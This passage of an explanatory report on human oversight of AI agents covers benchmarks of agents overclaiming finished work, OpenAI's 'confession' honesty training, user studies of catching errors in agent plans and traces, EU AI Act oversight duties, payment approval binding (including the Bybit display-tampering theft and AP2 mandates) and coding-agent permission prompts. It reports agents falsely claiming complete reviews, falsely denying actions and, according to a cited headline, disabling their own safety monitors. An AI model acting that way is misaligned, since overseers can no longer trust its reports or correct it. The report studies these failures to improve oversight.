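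The agents in OverclaimBench did have such evidence, because their own tool calls showed which files had never appeared. That makes simple ignorance less likely but doesn't rule out carelessness, since a model can fail to use a fact in its context. When Smyth and colleagues gave a model a single defective proof, in some runs the model restated the faulty step in its correct form and then certified that it had checked every line. They suggest that the model may have recognised a familiar argument and reconstructed it instead of checking the proof it was given.

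Agents can also record a problem and then ignore it. *DMAIC-Bench* (Peng, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) tested 13 models on industrial quality-control tasks in which a failed check, such as an unreliable measuring gauge, rules out the analysis that would normally follow. In 174 wrong decisions, the agent calculated the failed check correctly but ran the ruled-out analysis anyway. Experts reviewed a sample of reports from 11 of the agents and estimated that the reports relied on invalid evidence at 47% of the points where the agent should have stopped or changed course (interval 31% to 61%). Agents trying to hide the failed check would have had little reason to report its value, so they seem more likely to have carried on with the usual analysis out of habit than to have intended to deceive.

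Training could produce false reports without any mistake of this kind. If a grader reads the final report but not the log, admitting a gap may lower the agent's score, as showing a failed installation did in the analysis by Lang and colleagues. Smyth and colleagues also describe how this could happen without any error by the grader. If training tasks were so short that agents always finished them, "do the work" and "report that the work is done" would have earned the same reward, and the difference would appear only later, on a tedious task. They did not test either explanation, but they note that OpenAI attributed false claims by its o3 model to graders that had rewarded attempts that looked successful.

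Deception also requires that the agent represent its claim as false and make it to influence the reader. None of these datasets measures that. OverclaimBench defines an overclaim without reference to intent, and Tang and colleagues could not determine a cause for 48.17% of the inaccurate reports they found. In October 2026, OpenAI disclosed that one of its agents had falsely told a programmer that it had not taken an action, and that the company could not yet explain why, according to The Korea Times' *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own safety monitors* (2026).

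OverclaimBench cannot show whether errors run in both directions, which is the partial test for carelessness. The benchmark automatically labeled runs that touched every file, and the judge never considered whether those agents had understated their work. Yang and colleagues' categories include no understated successes, but users seldom complain about those.

A better test would tell some agents, but not others, that somebody will compare their report with the log. If the agents who were told made fewer false claims, that would suggest the claims respond to the chance of detection, though those agents might only have become more careful. The incentive and deception explanations could also both be true, since training could have created a disposition to deceive. The data are most useful for separating reports that the agent's own log contradicts from reports that were wrong because the log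 held no sign of the problem. Comparing reports with the log catches the first kind, whatever the cause.

### Rewarding an honest confession

If training rewards reports that look good, developers could add a second report and reward it for honesty instead. In December 2025, OpenAI announced an experiment of this kind, which it calls "confessions". As Quartz describes it, the model gives its normal answer, then writes a separate report that lists every explicit and implicit instruction, states whether it followed each one, and flags any invented facts or attempts to game the reward. A separate reward model scores the confession only for honesty and completeness. OpenAI presented the method as an early proof of concept.

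In a made-up example, an agent has read 60 of 100 files. The grader for the answer sees only the main report, and gives 10 points if the agent claims a complete review there and 6 if it admits the gap. An accurate confession, graded separately, earns another 5 points.

| Main report | Confession | Answer score | Confession score | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claims a complete review | Admits that the claim is false | 10 | 5 | 15 |
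| Claims a complete review | Reports no problems | 10 | 0 | 10 |
| Admits the gap | Reports no problems | 6 | 5 | 11 |

Lying in the confession gains the agent nothing, because the confession does not affect the score for the answer. A truthful "no problems" also earns as much as a truthful admission, so the agent has no reason to misbehave just to have something to confess, as it did when it copied a picture in the painting example. But with these scores the agent still does best by submitting a false report and then confessing to it. The overseer learns the truth only by reading the confession, because the main report is no more accurate than before. Correcting the main report would require a grader that checks it against the log.

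The grader for confessions does not have to be very accurate. If it gives full marks to a true confession with probability t and to a false one with probability s, an honest confession has the higher expected score whenever t is greater than s. No large penalty for lying is needed, because lying in a confession brings no separate gain, whereas copying did for Saunders's essay-writing agent. When the grader cannot tell true confessions from false ones, t equals s, so the incentive disappears and developers again face the problem of eliciting latent knowledge.

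A confession also covers only what the model recognises as a fault. If the Replit agent really did not know that a rollback was possible, it had nothing to confess on that point. Because a confession comes after the work, it can prompt a repair but is too late to prevent an irreversible action.

Evidence from an earlier attempt to train for honesty is discouraging but inconclusive. Smyth and colleagues report that OpenAI had trained models on impossible tasks and rewarded them for admitting failure. The GPT-5.6 models came out after that work, and in OverclaimBench they falsely claimed a complete review in 48.4% of their incomplete runs and were misleading in 93.6%. These results don't show whether the training helped, because there was no version without it for comparison. Admitting that a task is impossible may also be a different skill from admitting that one stopped early. OverclaimBench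 did not question agents separately after their reports, so it did not test confessions. A separate question might help, since the coding agents that Xu and colleagues studied could supply most of the missing information when asked.

The problem still affected OpenAI's releases in September 2026, when the company held back its next Astra model. ITPro's *OpenAI won't release next Astra model over safety worries* quotes Saachi Jain, the company's head of safety systems, as saying the model fell short on staying within its authorisation and on "how it communicates back to the user" about its work.

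Yang and colleagues propose scoring the report separately from the task. An evaluator would compare three reports on the same record of work: one that overstates the result, one that is accurate, and one that hedges everything. All three would get the same credit for the task, but only the accurate one would score well as a report. The hedged version matters because an agent penalised only for false claims could learn to claim very little, replacing overclaims with omissions. Yang and colleagues have not tested this as a training method, and they warn that an agent trained against an imperfect detector may learn to evade it.

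## How well people find errors in agents' plans and traces

Comparing a report with the record of work helps only if somebody notices the mismatches. Most overseers look for them by reading a plan beforehand or a trace afterwards. A trace is the running account that an agent's interface displays: the planned steps, a description of each action, summaries and often screenshots. In several experiments, researchers gave participants plans, traces or finished work with known faults and counted how many faults the participants caught.

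### Flawed plans for everyday tasks

In *Plan-Then-Execute* (He, Demartini and Gadiraju, 2025), 248 people recruited through an online platform used an agent for six tasks, such as setting alarms and booking flights. The agent ran on GPT-3.5-turbo, an older OpenAI model. It wrote a plan for each task and then carried it out in a simulation. Three of the plans were sound and three were flawed. One group could edit the plans, one could approve or change each action as it came up, one could do both and one could do neither. Participants earned a small bonus for every good plan and correct result.

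One task was to buy 10,000 euros with dollars and then sell 5,000 dollars for euros. In shortened form, the agent's plan was:

1. Log in to the account.
2. Conduct foreign exchange transactions.
   - 2.1 Buy euros (amount: 10,000).
   - 2.2 Sell US dollars (amount: 5,000).

The plan lists both trades with the right amounts, but the software turned each main step into a single tool call, so step 2 bought the euros without selling the dollars. Participants could fix this by splitting step 2 into two steps, and a tutorial had explained the rule. But only 10–13% of those who could edit the plan ended up with both trades, and none of the other participants did.

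The 127 people who could not edit plans all judged the same six. The published rates imply these counts:

| Task | Plan | Trusted the plan, of 127 | Correct results with no human involvement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two currency trades | Flawed | 107 | 0% |
| Credit card repayment | Flawed | 107 | 78% |
| Television repair | Flawed | 119 | 44% |
| Weekday alarms | Sound | 121 | 95% |
| Return flight | Sound | 109 | 98% |
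| Trip to Japan | Sound | 103 | 6% |

Participants trusted flawed plans 333 times out of 381, and sound plans also 333 times out of 381. If they had approved every plan they trusted, the likelihood ratio would have been 1, so approval would have carried no information about whether a plan was flawed.

This comparison is somewhat unfair to the participants. They had to judge whether the plan would lead to a correct outcome, and the flawed card repayment plan usually did. The fault in the currency plan also depended on an easily forgotten rule of this software. But trust did not closely match outcomes either, since 84% of people trusted the currency plan, which never worked.

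He and colleagues suggest that the flawed plans misled people because they were plausible. Every plan had a clear, logical structure and covered most of the request, so it looked right at first glance. The researchers did not test this explanation by varying the plans' plausibility, but some participants' comments support it. One participant reported mostly leaving the plans alone because "they looked fine".

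In the currency task, 20 of the 127 people distrusted the plan, but 58 distrusted the finished execution, probably because a missing sale is easier to notice than a badly divided step. The other 69 trusted the execution even though it had left out the sale, one of the two trades.

### What people changed when they could intervene

Of the 121 participants who could edit plans, 104 edited at least one. They repaired flawed plans but also damaged sound ones. In the alarm task, the share of correct results fell from 89–95% without editing to 75–82% with it. Across all six tasks, the groups got 47–56% of results right, with no significant difference between them. Involvement also increased people's mental workload and lowered their confidence, without making their trust more accurate.

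Letting people approve individual actions helped most with the trip to Japan. The plan was sound, but the agent tended to choose an itinerary that did not match the request. When people could override its choice, correct results rose from 6% to 23%. Most people still let the wrong choice through. The call that selected the itinerary contained only the value "route-1", so people had to compare that route with the request to find the error. Seeing the exact parameter therefore helps overseers only if they can tell what it refers to.

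The agent also produced a wrong result in 235 of 717 cases where the plan was sound, and no one could have caught these failures by reading the plan. In 48.9% of them, the agent chose the right operation but gave it a wrong parameter. Newer models probably make such errors less often.

### Errors missed in a list of steps

Computer-use agents, which operate a web browser much as a person does, produce longer traces for the overseer to read. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) cites a comparison of oversight strategies for such agents by Chen, Zhang and colleagues. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) examines how people check one of these agents, Microsoft's Magentic-UI. It reports three studies, each with 12 employees of a large technology firm, and eight people took part in both of the first two.

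In the first study, participants ran three tasks at once and could step in at any point. Of the 31 attempts that participants and the agent completed together, 16 were wrong. One participant had added garlic puffs and fries to a pizza order. According to the text trace, the agent had put three items in the cart, and the participant believed this, but the cart in the browser held only two. The interface could display the browser beside the text, so the participant could have caught the error by looking at the cart.

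Another task was to work out how much a family would save by buying annual passes to an aquarium. In six attempts the agent could not find the youth price and estimated it. Three of the six participants noticed, and none of them arrived at the right answer. Many participants looked mainly at the final result, and some opened the trace only if the result seemed odd, so a plausible estimate gave them no reason to look further.

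The second study tested three shorter displays of finished work. A flowchart showed the agent's steps, a cited summary linked its claims to screenshots, and a specification listed the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions. Participants recognised 39% of wrong answers with the flowchart, 52% with the cited summary and 65% with the specification. Each display came with different tasks, which may explain some of the difference.

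People who accepted a wrong answer often said that the agent's process had seemed reasonable. An agent can follow sensible steps and still misread a price in one of them, and a flowchart of the steps doesn't show the mistake. But people also struggled when the display told them too little about the process, and they went back to the full trace most often when using the specification.

### A clearer interface that caught no more errors

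For the third study, Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues combined the specification with the full trace. The interface marked each requirement with a green tick, a yellow question mark or a red cross, and linked it to the relevant text and screenshot. Twelve new participants judged four answers with it and four with the standard trace. Half of the answers were wrong. The counts in this table are inferred from the published averages.

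| | Standard trace | New interface |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong answers caught, of 24 | 13 | 13 |
| Right answers accepted, of 24 | 22 | 24 |
| Overall accuracy | 72.9% | 77.1% |
| Average time taken to catch a wrong answer | 271 seconds | 230 seconds |
| Average confidence when accepting a wrong answer (1 to 7) | 3.64 | 4.82 |

People found errors faster with the new interface than with the standard trace, but they did not find more of them, and they were more confident about the ones they missed. The small gain in accuracy came entirely from two right answers that people had rejected with the standard trace but accepted with the new interface.

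The study reports these differences as Hedges' g, which expresses a gap between two averages relative to how widely the individual values vary:

g = J × (difference between the averages) ÷ (pooled standard deviation)

The standard deviation measures the spread of the values, and J is a correction slightly below 1 that matters mainly in small samples. For the time people took to catch an error, the difference is 41 seconds, the pooled standard deviation is about 62 seconds and J is 0.97, so g is −0.65. The minus sign means people were faster with the new interface. By convention, 0.2 is a small effect, 0.5 a medium one and 0.8 a large one.

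| Measure | Hedges' g | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Time taken, errors caught | −0.65 | −1.54 to 0.12 |
| Time taken, all answers | −0.29 | −1.95 to 1.26 |
| Accuracy | 0.18 | −0.52 to 0.94 |
| Confidence, errors missed | 0.85 | 0.01 to 1.88 |

With samples this small, the intervals are very wide. The interval for accuracy runs from a moderate decline to a large improvement, so the study does not rule out an effect of the interface on accuracy. If the interface had raised detection from 54% to 70%, participants would have caught only about four more errors out of 24, a difference that chance could easily hide. The interval for speed includes zero. The interval for confidence barely excludes zero and is based on 22 missed errors, some of which were missed by the same people.

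The interface's design also gives reason to expect faster review without better detection. The researchers wrote its annotations by hand, but based them on the agent's own account. If the trace wrongly said the agent had met a requirement, the interface showed a green tick. The interface therefore made the self-report easier to navigate but did not check it against anything else. Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues suspect that the ticks may have contributed to the misplaced confidence.

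Participants still did much better than those who judged plans in the study by He and colleagues. With the standard trace, they accepted 11 of 24 wrong answers and 22 of 24 right ones. This is a likelihood ratio of 0.5, so their review halved the odds that an accepted answer was wrong. They could open the websites themselves, and many simply redid the task. Several said they would not put in this much effort in everyday use.

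### Silent defects and confident reviewers

Reviewers can get independent evidence about code by running it. In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) gave 36 people six short Python tasks each, with a coding agent that wrote the solutions. The agent's code was correct in two of the tasks. In two others, it had a visible failure, which the automatic checks caught and explained. In the remaining two, the checks missed a silent defect that broke one of the written requirements. The instructions included a warning that the checks covered only basic functionality.

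Participants readily identified the visible failures. Of 71 silent defects with usable results, they fixed 28 and missed 43. In 34 of those misses, they rated their confidence that the solution met every requirement at 4 or 5 out of 5. Their average confidence was only slightly higher when they had fixed the defect (4.30 in the first round of tasks and 4.22 in the second) than when they had missed it (4.12 and 3.94).

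Few of the misses came from people who did nothing. Dissanayake and colleagues traced how far each review got:

| Stage reached | Tasks, of 71 |
|---|---|
| Did something beyond the required check | 65 |
| Examined a risk specific to the task | 40 |
| Produced evidence that exposed the defect | 35 |
| Recognised the defect | 30 |
| Fixed it | 26 |

(People fixed two more defects without a targeted test.)

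The largest drop was between reviewers who checked anything at all and those who checked something relevant to the error. In a billing task, for example, the code ignored refunds when it should have subtracted them. Rerunning the supplied example or asking the agent to check its own work might not reveal this. Testing a charge followed by an equal refund would, because the balance should be zero, but to think of that test, the reviewer has to know which requirement could fail. Detection rose with programming skill, from 17% among beginners to 57% among advanced programmers, but was unrelated to experience using AI agents.

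Time spent was a better sign of detection than confidence. People spent 10.8 minutes on the tasks where they fixed the defect and 5.8 on those where they missed it, although some of the extra time went on fixing it. The share of defects they fixed rose from 28% in the first round to 51% in the second. They had seen their first-round results by then and may have learned from them what to look for, or they may just have had more practice.

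A visible failure may make people more careful, but perhaps not for long. Participants fixed 12 of 24 silent defects that came straight after a visible failure, but only 1 of 11 when one correct task came in between. The second figure comes from only six people, so this is a weak result. If it holds up, people overseeing an agent that usually succeeds would stop looking for defects.

These were short exercises with planted defects, and reviewers detected between 8% and 75% of them depending on the task. The overall rate of 39% is therefore a poor guide to how many defects reviewers catch in ordinary work. The finding about confidence is more useful to an organisation, because it suggests that asking reviewers how sure they are would not reveal which reviews had failed.

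### What developers do at work, and automation bias

Developers in these experiments knew that somebody was studying them. Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu (2026), in *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*, interviewed 17 experienced developers in July and August 2025 about how they oversee agents in their jobs. Twelve worked at Microsoft, as the researchers do. The developers put much of their effort into the time before the agent starts, by restricting what it can do and working out a plan with it. They rarely watched the agent as it worked. Most of what they described as oversight was review afterwards, and they used four shortcuts to make it manageable:

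- They treated the agent's plan as a faithful account of what it did.
- They took passing tests as proof that the code was correct.
- They skimmed summaries, explanations and code for anything that looked wrong.
- They trusted the agent when the subject was new to them.

One developer described skimming the agent's explanations and changes to confirm that "it did the right thing based on what it said". This can show that the changes match the explanations, but both may be wrong. Treating the plan as a record of the work is even riskier, because agents often depart from their plans.

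However, one developer read and approved every line of serious code, and several checked less carefully only when building prototypes. Dhanorkar and colleagues regard the shortcuts as necessary adaptations rather than laziness, because reading everything would cancel the time saved by using an agent. Their sample is small and drawn mostly from one company, and the interviews rely on self-reports. But the participants were experienced users with ample resources, and people with less expertise would probably find checking harder.

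The fourth shortcut is a clear case of automation bias, the tendency to defer to an automated system's output instead of seeking or weighing other evidence. It predates AI agents and affects experts too. *Doctrine as a Fixed Point* (2026) cites a randomised study by Wang and colleagues in which 40 clinicians diagnosed ruptured knee ligaments from MRI scans. Automation bias accounted for 45.5% of the errors they made with AI assistance. (Approval fatigue, in which people stop reading because they face too many requests, is a separate problem.)

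Automation bias explains why the participant believed the trace about the shopping cart, since contrary evidence was readily available. It explains less about the silent defects, where people did look for other evidence but ran tests that could not expose the fault. Warning people about automation bias might help in the first case, but in the second they needed to know what to test.

### What Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires

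European law makes resistance to automation bias part of an overseer's job. Article 14 of the AI Act requires providers to design high-risk AI systems so that people can oversee them effectively. As *Doctrine as a Fixed Point* summarises it, the overseer must be able to:

- understand what the system can and cannot do;
- stay alert to automation bias;
- interpret the output correctly;
- disregard or override the output;
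- stop the system.

Article 26 requires the organisation using the system to assign human oversight to competent, trained staff with enough authority to carry it out.

These duties apply from 2 December 2027 for the high-risk uses listed in Annex III of the Act, which include recruitment. An amending law known as the Digital Omnibus postponed the start from 2 August 2026. For AI in products already covered by EU safety laws (Annex I), the duties apply from 2 August 2028. Article 14 covers only high-risk systems, so an agent that tidies up a software company's test accounts would usually fall outside it.

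Suppose a company uses an agent to screen job applicants and send rejections. The agent writes, "I will shortlist the 20 strongest candidates and notify the rest." A recruiter reads this and can approve or refuse the plan, but doesn't know that the agent's filter removes anyone with a gap in their employment history.

The recruiter has the power to override, which is an important part of what Article 14 requires. *Doctrine as a Fixed Point* argues that the test is whether a person can override the system, not whether a person is present. But the recruiter has no reason to use this power, because the summary does not mention the filter. They also cannot interpret the output correctly without knowing how the agent produced it. Once the rejections have gone out, an override can no longer prevent them.

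*Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (2025) cites a stricter account, in which an effective overseer needs causal power over the system, epistemic access (adequate knowledge of the system and the situation), self-control and fitting intentions. The recruiter has causal power and may well be careful and well-meaning, but lacks epistemic access to the fact that matters. *Constitutive vs. Corrective* (2026) similarly argues that a system is "effectively overseen" only if the person in the loop has a real capacity to reduce risk.

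On this reading, a summary alone would satisfy Article 14 only where the relevant risks reliably show up in it. That might be true of an agent that drafts a rejection letter and presents the whole text for approval, but it is not true of the screening agent. This is an interpretation, and regulators cannot enforce the duties until they begin to apply in December 2027. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (2026) also notes that researchers do not yet understand when human oversight is effective, which makes it hard for a company to know in advance whether it complies.

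One danger is that companies will comply by adding explanations. *On the Challenges of Using LLMs in High-Risk AI Recruitment* (2026) turns Article 14 into questions for checking compliance. One question is what information the overseer receives to reduce automation bias, with confidence scores and explanations as examples. The interface that Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues built gave people many explanations, but they caught no more errors with it. Another question is whether more than one person oversees each case. That might help, but two recruiters who read the same summary would both be unaware of the filter.

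A company could measure how well its oversight works as these researchers did, by planting known faults in a test version of the system and counting how many its overseers catch. The screening company, for example, could include some runs with an unlawful filter and see whether recruiters refuse those runs more often than the others. If they don't, the company would need to show recruiters the filter itself.

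## Payment approval: showing and binding the amount and the payee

Banks have long asked customers to approve the parameters of a payment. Someone who confirms an online transfer sees "€250 to Novak Plumbing" and an account number, whereas an agent might summarize the same payment only as "settle the outstanding bill". A display produced by the bank's own software is also a verifiable disclosure, so the customer doesn't have to consider what its author stands to gain.

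Such an approval controls the payment only if the payer sees the same amount and payee that the bank will use, and the approval is bound to them, so that it becomes void if either changes. If the first condition fails, the payer approves one payment while the bank receives instructions for another. If the second fails, someone can substitute a different payee after the payer has seen the right one.

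### Dynamic linking in EU payment rules

EU payment law generally requires strong customer authentication, in which payers prove who they are in at least two ways, such as with a password and a phone. This produces an authentication code. For remote payments, such as online transfers, Article 5 of the European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2018/389* (2018) also requires "dynamic linking", which ties the code to one payment. In the consolidated text of September 2023, the payment provider must ensure that:

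- the payer knows the amount and the payee;
- the code is specific to that amount and payee;
- the code it accepts corresponds to the amount and payee the payer originally agreed to;
- any change to the amount or the payee invalidates the code.

The last three requirements cover the second condition. For the first, Article 5 also requires providers to protect the integrity of the information the payer sees, throughout the process.

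The rules do not prescribe a technology. The Official Journal of the European Union (2018) mentions one-time passwords and digital signatures as options, and the European Banking Authority has confirmed that the payer's own device need not calculate the code. In one simple design, the payer's device and the bank share a secret key:

code = F(secret key, amount, payee, one-time number)

F is a function whose output nobody can predict without the key, and the bank issues a new one-time number for each payment. Suppose a customer approves €250 to the plumber and the device produces the code 481 920. When an instruction arrives, the bank recalculates the code from the amount and payee in that instruction. (All the codes here are invented.)

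| Instruction the bank receives | Payer's code | Code the bank calculates | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| €250 to the plumber | 481 920 | 481 920 | The bank pays |
| €250 to a thief | 481 920 | 077 356 | The bank refuses |
| €2,500 to the plumber | 481 920 | 639 204 | The bank refuses |
| €250 to the plumber, sent a second time | 481 920 | 481 920 | The bank refuses, because it has already accepted this code |

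The thief can change the payee but can't calculate the matching code without the key. A six-digit code for the original payment has a one-in-a-million chance of matching the altered one, and the regulation requires the bank to block further attempts after at most five consecutive failures.

The code offers no protection if the thief changes the payee before the customer approves, because the device would then calculate a valid code for the thief's account. An accurate display would let the customer notice the change, but a display under the thief's control would still show the plumber's name. The regulation therefore requires measures such as a separate, secure environment for payment software on phones and other devices that run many programs.

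Binding also covers only the values that go into the code. For a batch of payments, Article 5 requires a code specific to the total amount and the payees. Suppose a company approves €100 to one supplier and €900 to another. If someone swaps the two amounts, the total and the payees stay the same, so a code that met only this minimum would still be valid. Large batches are also hard to read. One file might contain thousands of account numbers, according to a question submitted to the European Banking Authority.

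Providers may skip strong authentication for a remote payment of up to €30 if the payer's earlier payments since the last authentication total no more than €100 or number no more than five. They may also skip it for payees on a list the payer has approved. People probably read a larger share of authentication requests when there are fewer of them, but approving a payee in advance does not bind the amount of any later payment.

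### Blind and clear signing in cryptocurrency wallets

Cryptocurrency users approve a transaction by signing it with a secret key, often held on a small device called a hardware wallet. The signature covers a hash, a short code computed from the transaction data that changes if any of the data changes. This binds the approval very strongly to that data, and there is no bank to reverse a mistake. But for years many wallets showed people only the hash or the raw data, which few could interpret. Approving data one can't read is called blind signing.

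*EIP 712*, by Bloemen, Logvinov and Evans, addresses part of this problem by setting a standard for signing data with named and typed fields, so a wallet can display each field. In an example from Ethernauta's *EIP-712*, the owner of a digital currency permits someone else to spend it, and the fields are the owner, the spender, the value, a one-time number and a deadline.

Named fields can still be hard to read. The currency in this invented example has six decimal places, so the value is a whole number of millionths, the currency's smallest unit. The deadline is a count of seconds since 1970, and the spender is a long string of characters. Trail of Bits, in *Implement EIP-7730 today* (2025), calls the standard a step forward "but not enough". Castillo, Rein and colleagues (2024) proposed a further standard, *ERC-7730*, which is still a draft. It adds a file specifying how the wallet should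 label and format each field.

| Type of signing | What the wallet displays |
|---|---|
| Blind | 0x7c1e…94af |
| Typed fields | spender: 0x52b8…e01d; value: 250000000; deadline: 1798761600 |
| Clear | Allow Example Shop to spend up to 250 USDC until 1 January 2027 |

The *Clear Signing overview* from Ledger, a hardware wallet maker, describes the aim of clear signing as "what you see is what you sign". Clear signing's formatting rules can replace a huge number with "Unlimited", as Ledger shows for permissions to spend. Otherwise, a permission for the largest possible value would appear as a 78-digit number.

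However, clear signing again relies on a description that somebody has to write. If the file labels the spender as "recipient of refund", the signature still binds the correct address, but the person approving it misunderstands what the address is for. One participant in *EIP-7730*, a public discussion of the proposal, calls the file "just data" and argues that trust has to come from attestation, in which somebody vouches for the file. Another participant wants wallets to distinguish a file that nobody vouches for from one that somebody has withdrawn as malicious. Sourcify's *Introduction to ERC-7730* also notes the difficulty of covering millions of contracts, the programs that these transactions call. Still, independent experts can check a label once for everybody who uses it, whereas an agent writes a new summary for each task.

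### The Bybit theft

On 21 February 2025, thieves took more than $1.4 billion from Bybit, a cryptocurrency exchange. *In-Depth Technical Analysis of the Bybit Hack* (Rivas, Santos and Sanz, 2025) describes it as the largest cryptocurrency theft on record. The money was in a wallet that Bybit kept offline, and every transfer needed several people's approval.

The signers reviewed transactions in a web interface called Safe{Wallet} and signed with hardware wallets. The attackers altered what the interface displayed, so the signers saw a routine transfer while their hardware wallets received a different transaction. That transaction replaced the program controlling the offline wallet, which let the attackers empty it.

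Three of six authorised people had to sign the transaction. According to Cyfrin Updraft's *Case Study Bybit Hack*, Bybit's chief executive, Ben Zhou, signed last. He checked the web address and the destination in the interface but "didn't check fully" the details on his hardware wallet. Cyfrin notes that the hardware wallets showed the malicious transaction, although such data can be hard to verify on them.

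All three signatures were valid and authorised exactly the data that the devices had signed. The binding worked as designed, but the interface did not display that data.

Requiring three signers added little protection because they relied on the same interface, so one false display could deceive them all. If each signer had independently had a 10% chance of missing a bad transaction, all three would have missed it only once in a thousand times.

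Trail of Bits' *How Threat Modeling Could Have Prevented the $1.5B Bybit Hack* (2025) recommends a second check using a script on a separate, secure computer. The script calculates the transaction's hash, and the signer compares it byte by byte with the hash on the hardware wallet. A mismatch means the device is about to sign something else, but the signer must still understand what the transaction does, because a match shows only that both machines have the same transaction.

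### Signed mandates for payments by AI agents

When an AI agent shops for someone, it usually assembles the purchase that the person approves. In September 2025 Google announced the Agent Payments Protocol (AP2), a set of rules for such payments, with support from more than 60 firms, according to PYMNTS's *Google Unveils a Payment Protocol for AI-Driven Commerce*. AP2's designers assume that nobody can reliably prevent prompt injection, so they treat every language model involved as a potential attacker.

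AP2's *Agentic Payment Protocol (v0.2)* relies on mandates, which are signed records of what the user has authorised. A checkout mandate covers the goods, and a payment mandate covers the payment for them. When the user is present, a purchase works as follows:

1. The agent fills a basket, and the merchant signs the final checkout with its items and price.
2. The agent writes the content of both mandates and passes it to a "Trusted Surface", a screen run by ordinary software without a language model.
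3. The Trusted Surface displays the content, asks the user for consent and authentication, such as a fingerprint, and signs the mandates.
4. The merchant and the payment companies verify the mandates before completing the purchase.

Both mandates contain a hash of the merchant's signed checkout. If the price changes from $199 to $299 after the user approves, the hash no longer matches and the merchant must reject the mandate. This extends dynamic linking beyond the amount and payee to the contents of the basket.

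Most of a mandate consists of structured fields, with some natural language alongside them.

| Subject | Structured fields | Natural language |
|---|---|---|
| Payee | Merchant ID, website | Merchant's name |
| Amount | Whole number of cents, currency code | None |
| Goods | Item ID, quantity | Item's title |
| Means of payment | ID, type | Description, such as a card's last four digits |
| Validity | Creation and expiry times (optional) | None |

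Software can check the structured fields exactly if everyone fills them in the same way. An example in AP2's own documentation, *Payment Mandate*, gets this wrong by writing a $100.50 spending limit as 100.50 in a field that calls for whole cents, where it should be 10050.

The screen also has to match the mandate. AP2's *Agent Payments Protocol Documentation* includes a sample request in which the agent sends the text for the confirmation screen separately from the mandates. The text and the mandates match in the example. But the merchant and the payment companies verify the mandates, not the screen text, so the wallet would have to catch any mismatch. An interface that did not compare the two would have the same weakness as the one Bybit's signers used.

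### What the user approves before leaving

A user may want an agent to buy something later, for instance when a price falls. The user then signs "open" mandates, which set limits on a purchase that does not exist yet. Once the agent finds a suitable checkout, it signs "closed" mandates for that exact purchase with its own key. The merchant and the payment companies check these against the user's limits, and they must treat any limit they do not recognise as a failure. The documentation's sample purchase looks like this:

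| | What the user approved | What the agent bought |
|---|---|---|
| Payee | Demo Merchant | Demo Merchant |
| Amount | Up to $200 | $199 |
| Item title | SuperShoe Limited Edition Gold | SuperShoe Limited Edition Gold — Women's 9 |
| Time | Within one hour | 13 seconds later |

The user approved a range of possible payments here, whereas dynamic linking would require one exact amount. The open mandate also gives the shoe size only in the item ID, which ends in "womens_9_0" and which the merchant's software uses to match items. If the screen showed only the title, a user who wanted size 8 could approve size 9 without seeing a mistake. An agent that paired the right title with the wrong ID could cause the same problem, and nothing would change after the approval to reveal it.

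Some wishes do not fit the standard fields. One of AP2's examples is a request for two concert tickets close to the main stage for no more than $1,000. A payment mandate can enforce the price limit, but it has no standard field for "close to the main stage". Somebody would have to translate this into a list of acceptable ticket IDs or define a new kind of limit. Otherwise the agent decides what counts as close, and the merchant cannot check that decision against the mandate. A merchant that is unsure can ask the user to return and confirm.

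The protocol also requires the agent to repeat back what it thinks the user wants before the user leaves. Like any stated plan, this helps users correct misunderstandings. An earlier version relied more heavily on such text. It required a natural-language description but made a list of permitted merchants optional, according to Docs.rs' *a2a-ap2 0.3.1*, the documentation of a software library for that version.

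Preventing an approval from being used twice is harder when the user is away. A European bank must accept an authentication code only once. Under AP2, the agent's software is supposed to reuse an open mandate only if the merchant or a payment company has rejected the first attempt. The protocol also allows payment companies to refuse overlapping purchases, but does not require it. If both safeguards failed in the sample purchase, the agent could buy two pairs for a total of $398, with each payment under the $200 limit.

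### What a binding approval cannot tell the payer

If the display is accurate and the keys are secure, a binding approval guarantees that the money goes to the approved payee and that the amount matches what the user approved or stays within the approved limit. It does not show that the purchase is a good one. An attacker's text on a web page might lead the agent to choose an overpriced shoe from a genuine shop. The user would see the correct shop, shoe and price, and could approve the purchase without knowing that another shop charges half as much. AP2's designers accept that an agent can choose badly, and rely on the user's limits to cap the loss.

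Suppose that 50 of every 1,000 purchases an agent proposes are unwanted. In 20 of them the payee or the amount is wrong, and in the other 30 both are right but the product does not serve the user's purpose. A user who reads every display perfectly but checks nothing else rejects the 20 and approves the remaining 980. The share of unwanted purchases falls from 5% of those proposed to about 3.1% of those approved, and a stronger signature would not reduce it further. Real users would do worse, like the people who let an agent choose the wrong itinerary when the call contained only "route-1".

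A signed mandate could make an unwise purchase harder to undo. AP2 mandates are meant to serve as evidence in disputes, where a payment network can compare the user's complaint with what the user signed. That would help a user who was charged $299 for a $199 purchase, but the mandate would support the merchant if the user simply regretted buying the shoes at $199.

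## Tool-call approval in coding agents: parameters against descriptions

A bank can show the amount and the payee on one small screen, but a coding agent's tool call might contain any command the computer accepts. The exact text is therefore harder to read, and for some calls it doesn't determine what will happen.

### What a permission prompt displays

A model only requests a command, and the developer's application runs it, as Anthropic's *bash tool* documentation explains. The application can therefore pause to ask a person first, which is what a permission prompt does:

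1. The model issues a tool call.
2. The application holds the call and checks it against any fixed rules, which may allow or refuse it at once.
3. If no rule decides, the application displays the call and waits.
4. If the person approves, the application runs the call. If they refuse, the model learns this and continues without it.

In Manual mode, Claude Code asks for approval before most actions that edit files, run shell commands (typed instructions to the operating system) or reach the network, according to Anthropic's *permission modes* documentation.

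The developer of the application chooses what the person sees. For agents built on Amazon's cloud platform, AWS's *AGENTSEC04-BP02 Human-in-the-loop for critical decisions* describes a confirmation step that returns the function's name and parameter values for a yes-or-no answer. Other tools combine the call with a description. In one third-party agent library published on docs.rs, a shell call has one field for the command and another for a 5-to-10-word description of it. The agent writes both, but only the command runs. If the two disagree, a person who reads only the description approves a command that does something different from what they read.

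Vajha (2026), a security engineer, warns in a conference talk abstract that approval screens can become "misleading security boundaries" when the user approves a clean summary without seeing the full parameters, the source data, the agent's earlier steps or the later effects. The abstract gives no data on how common this is.

### The account deletion in both forms

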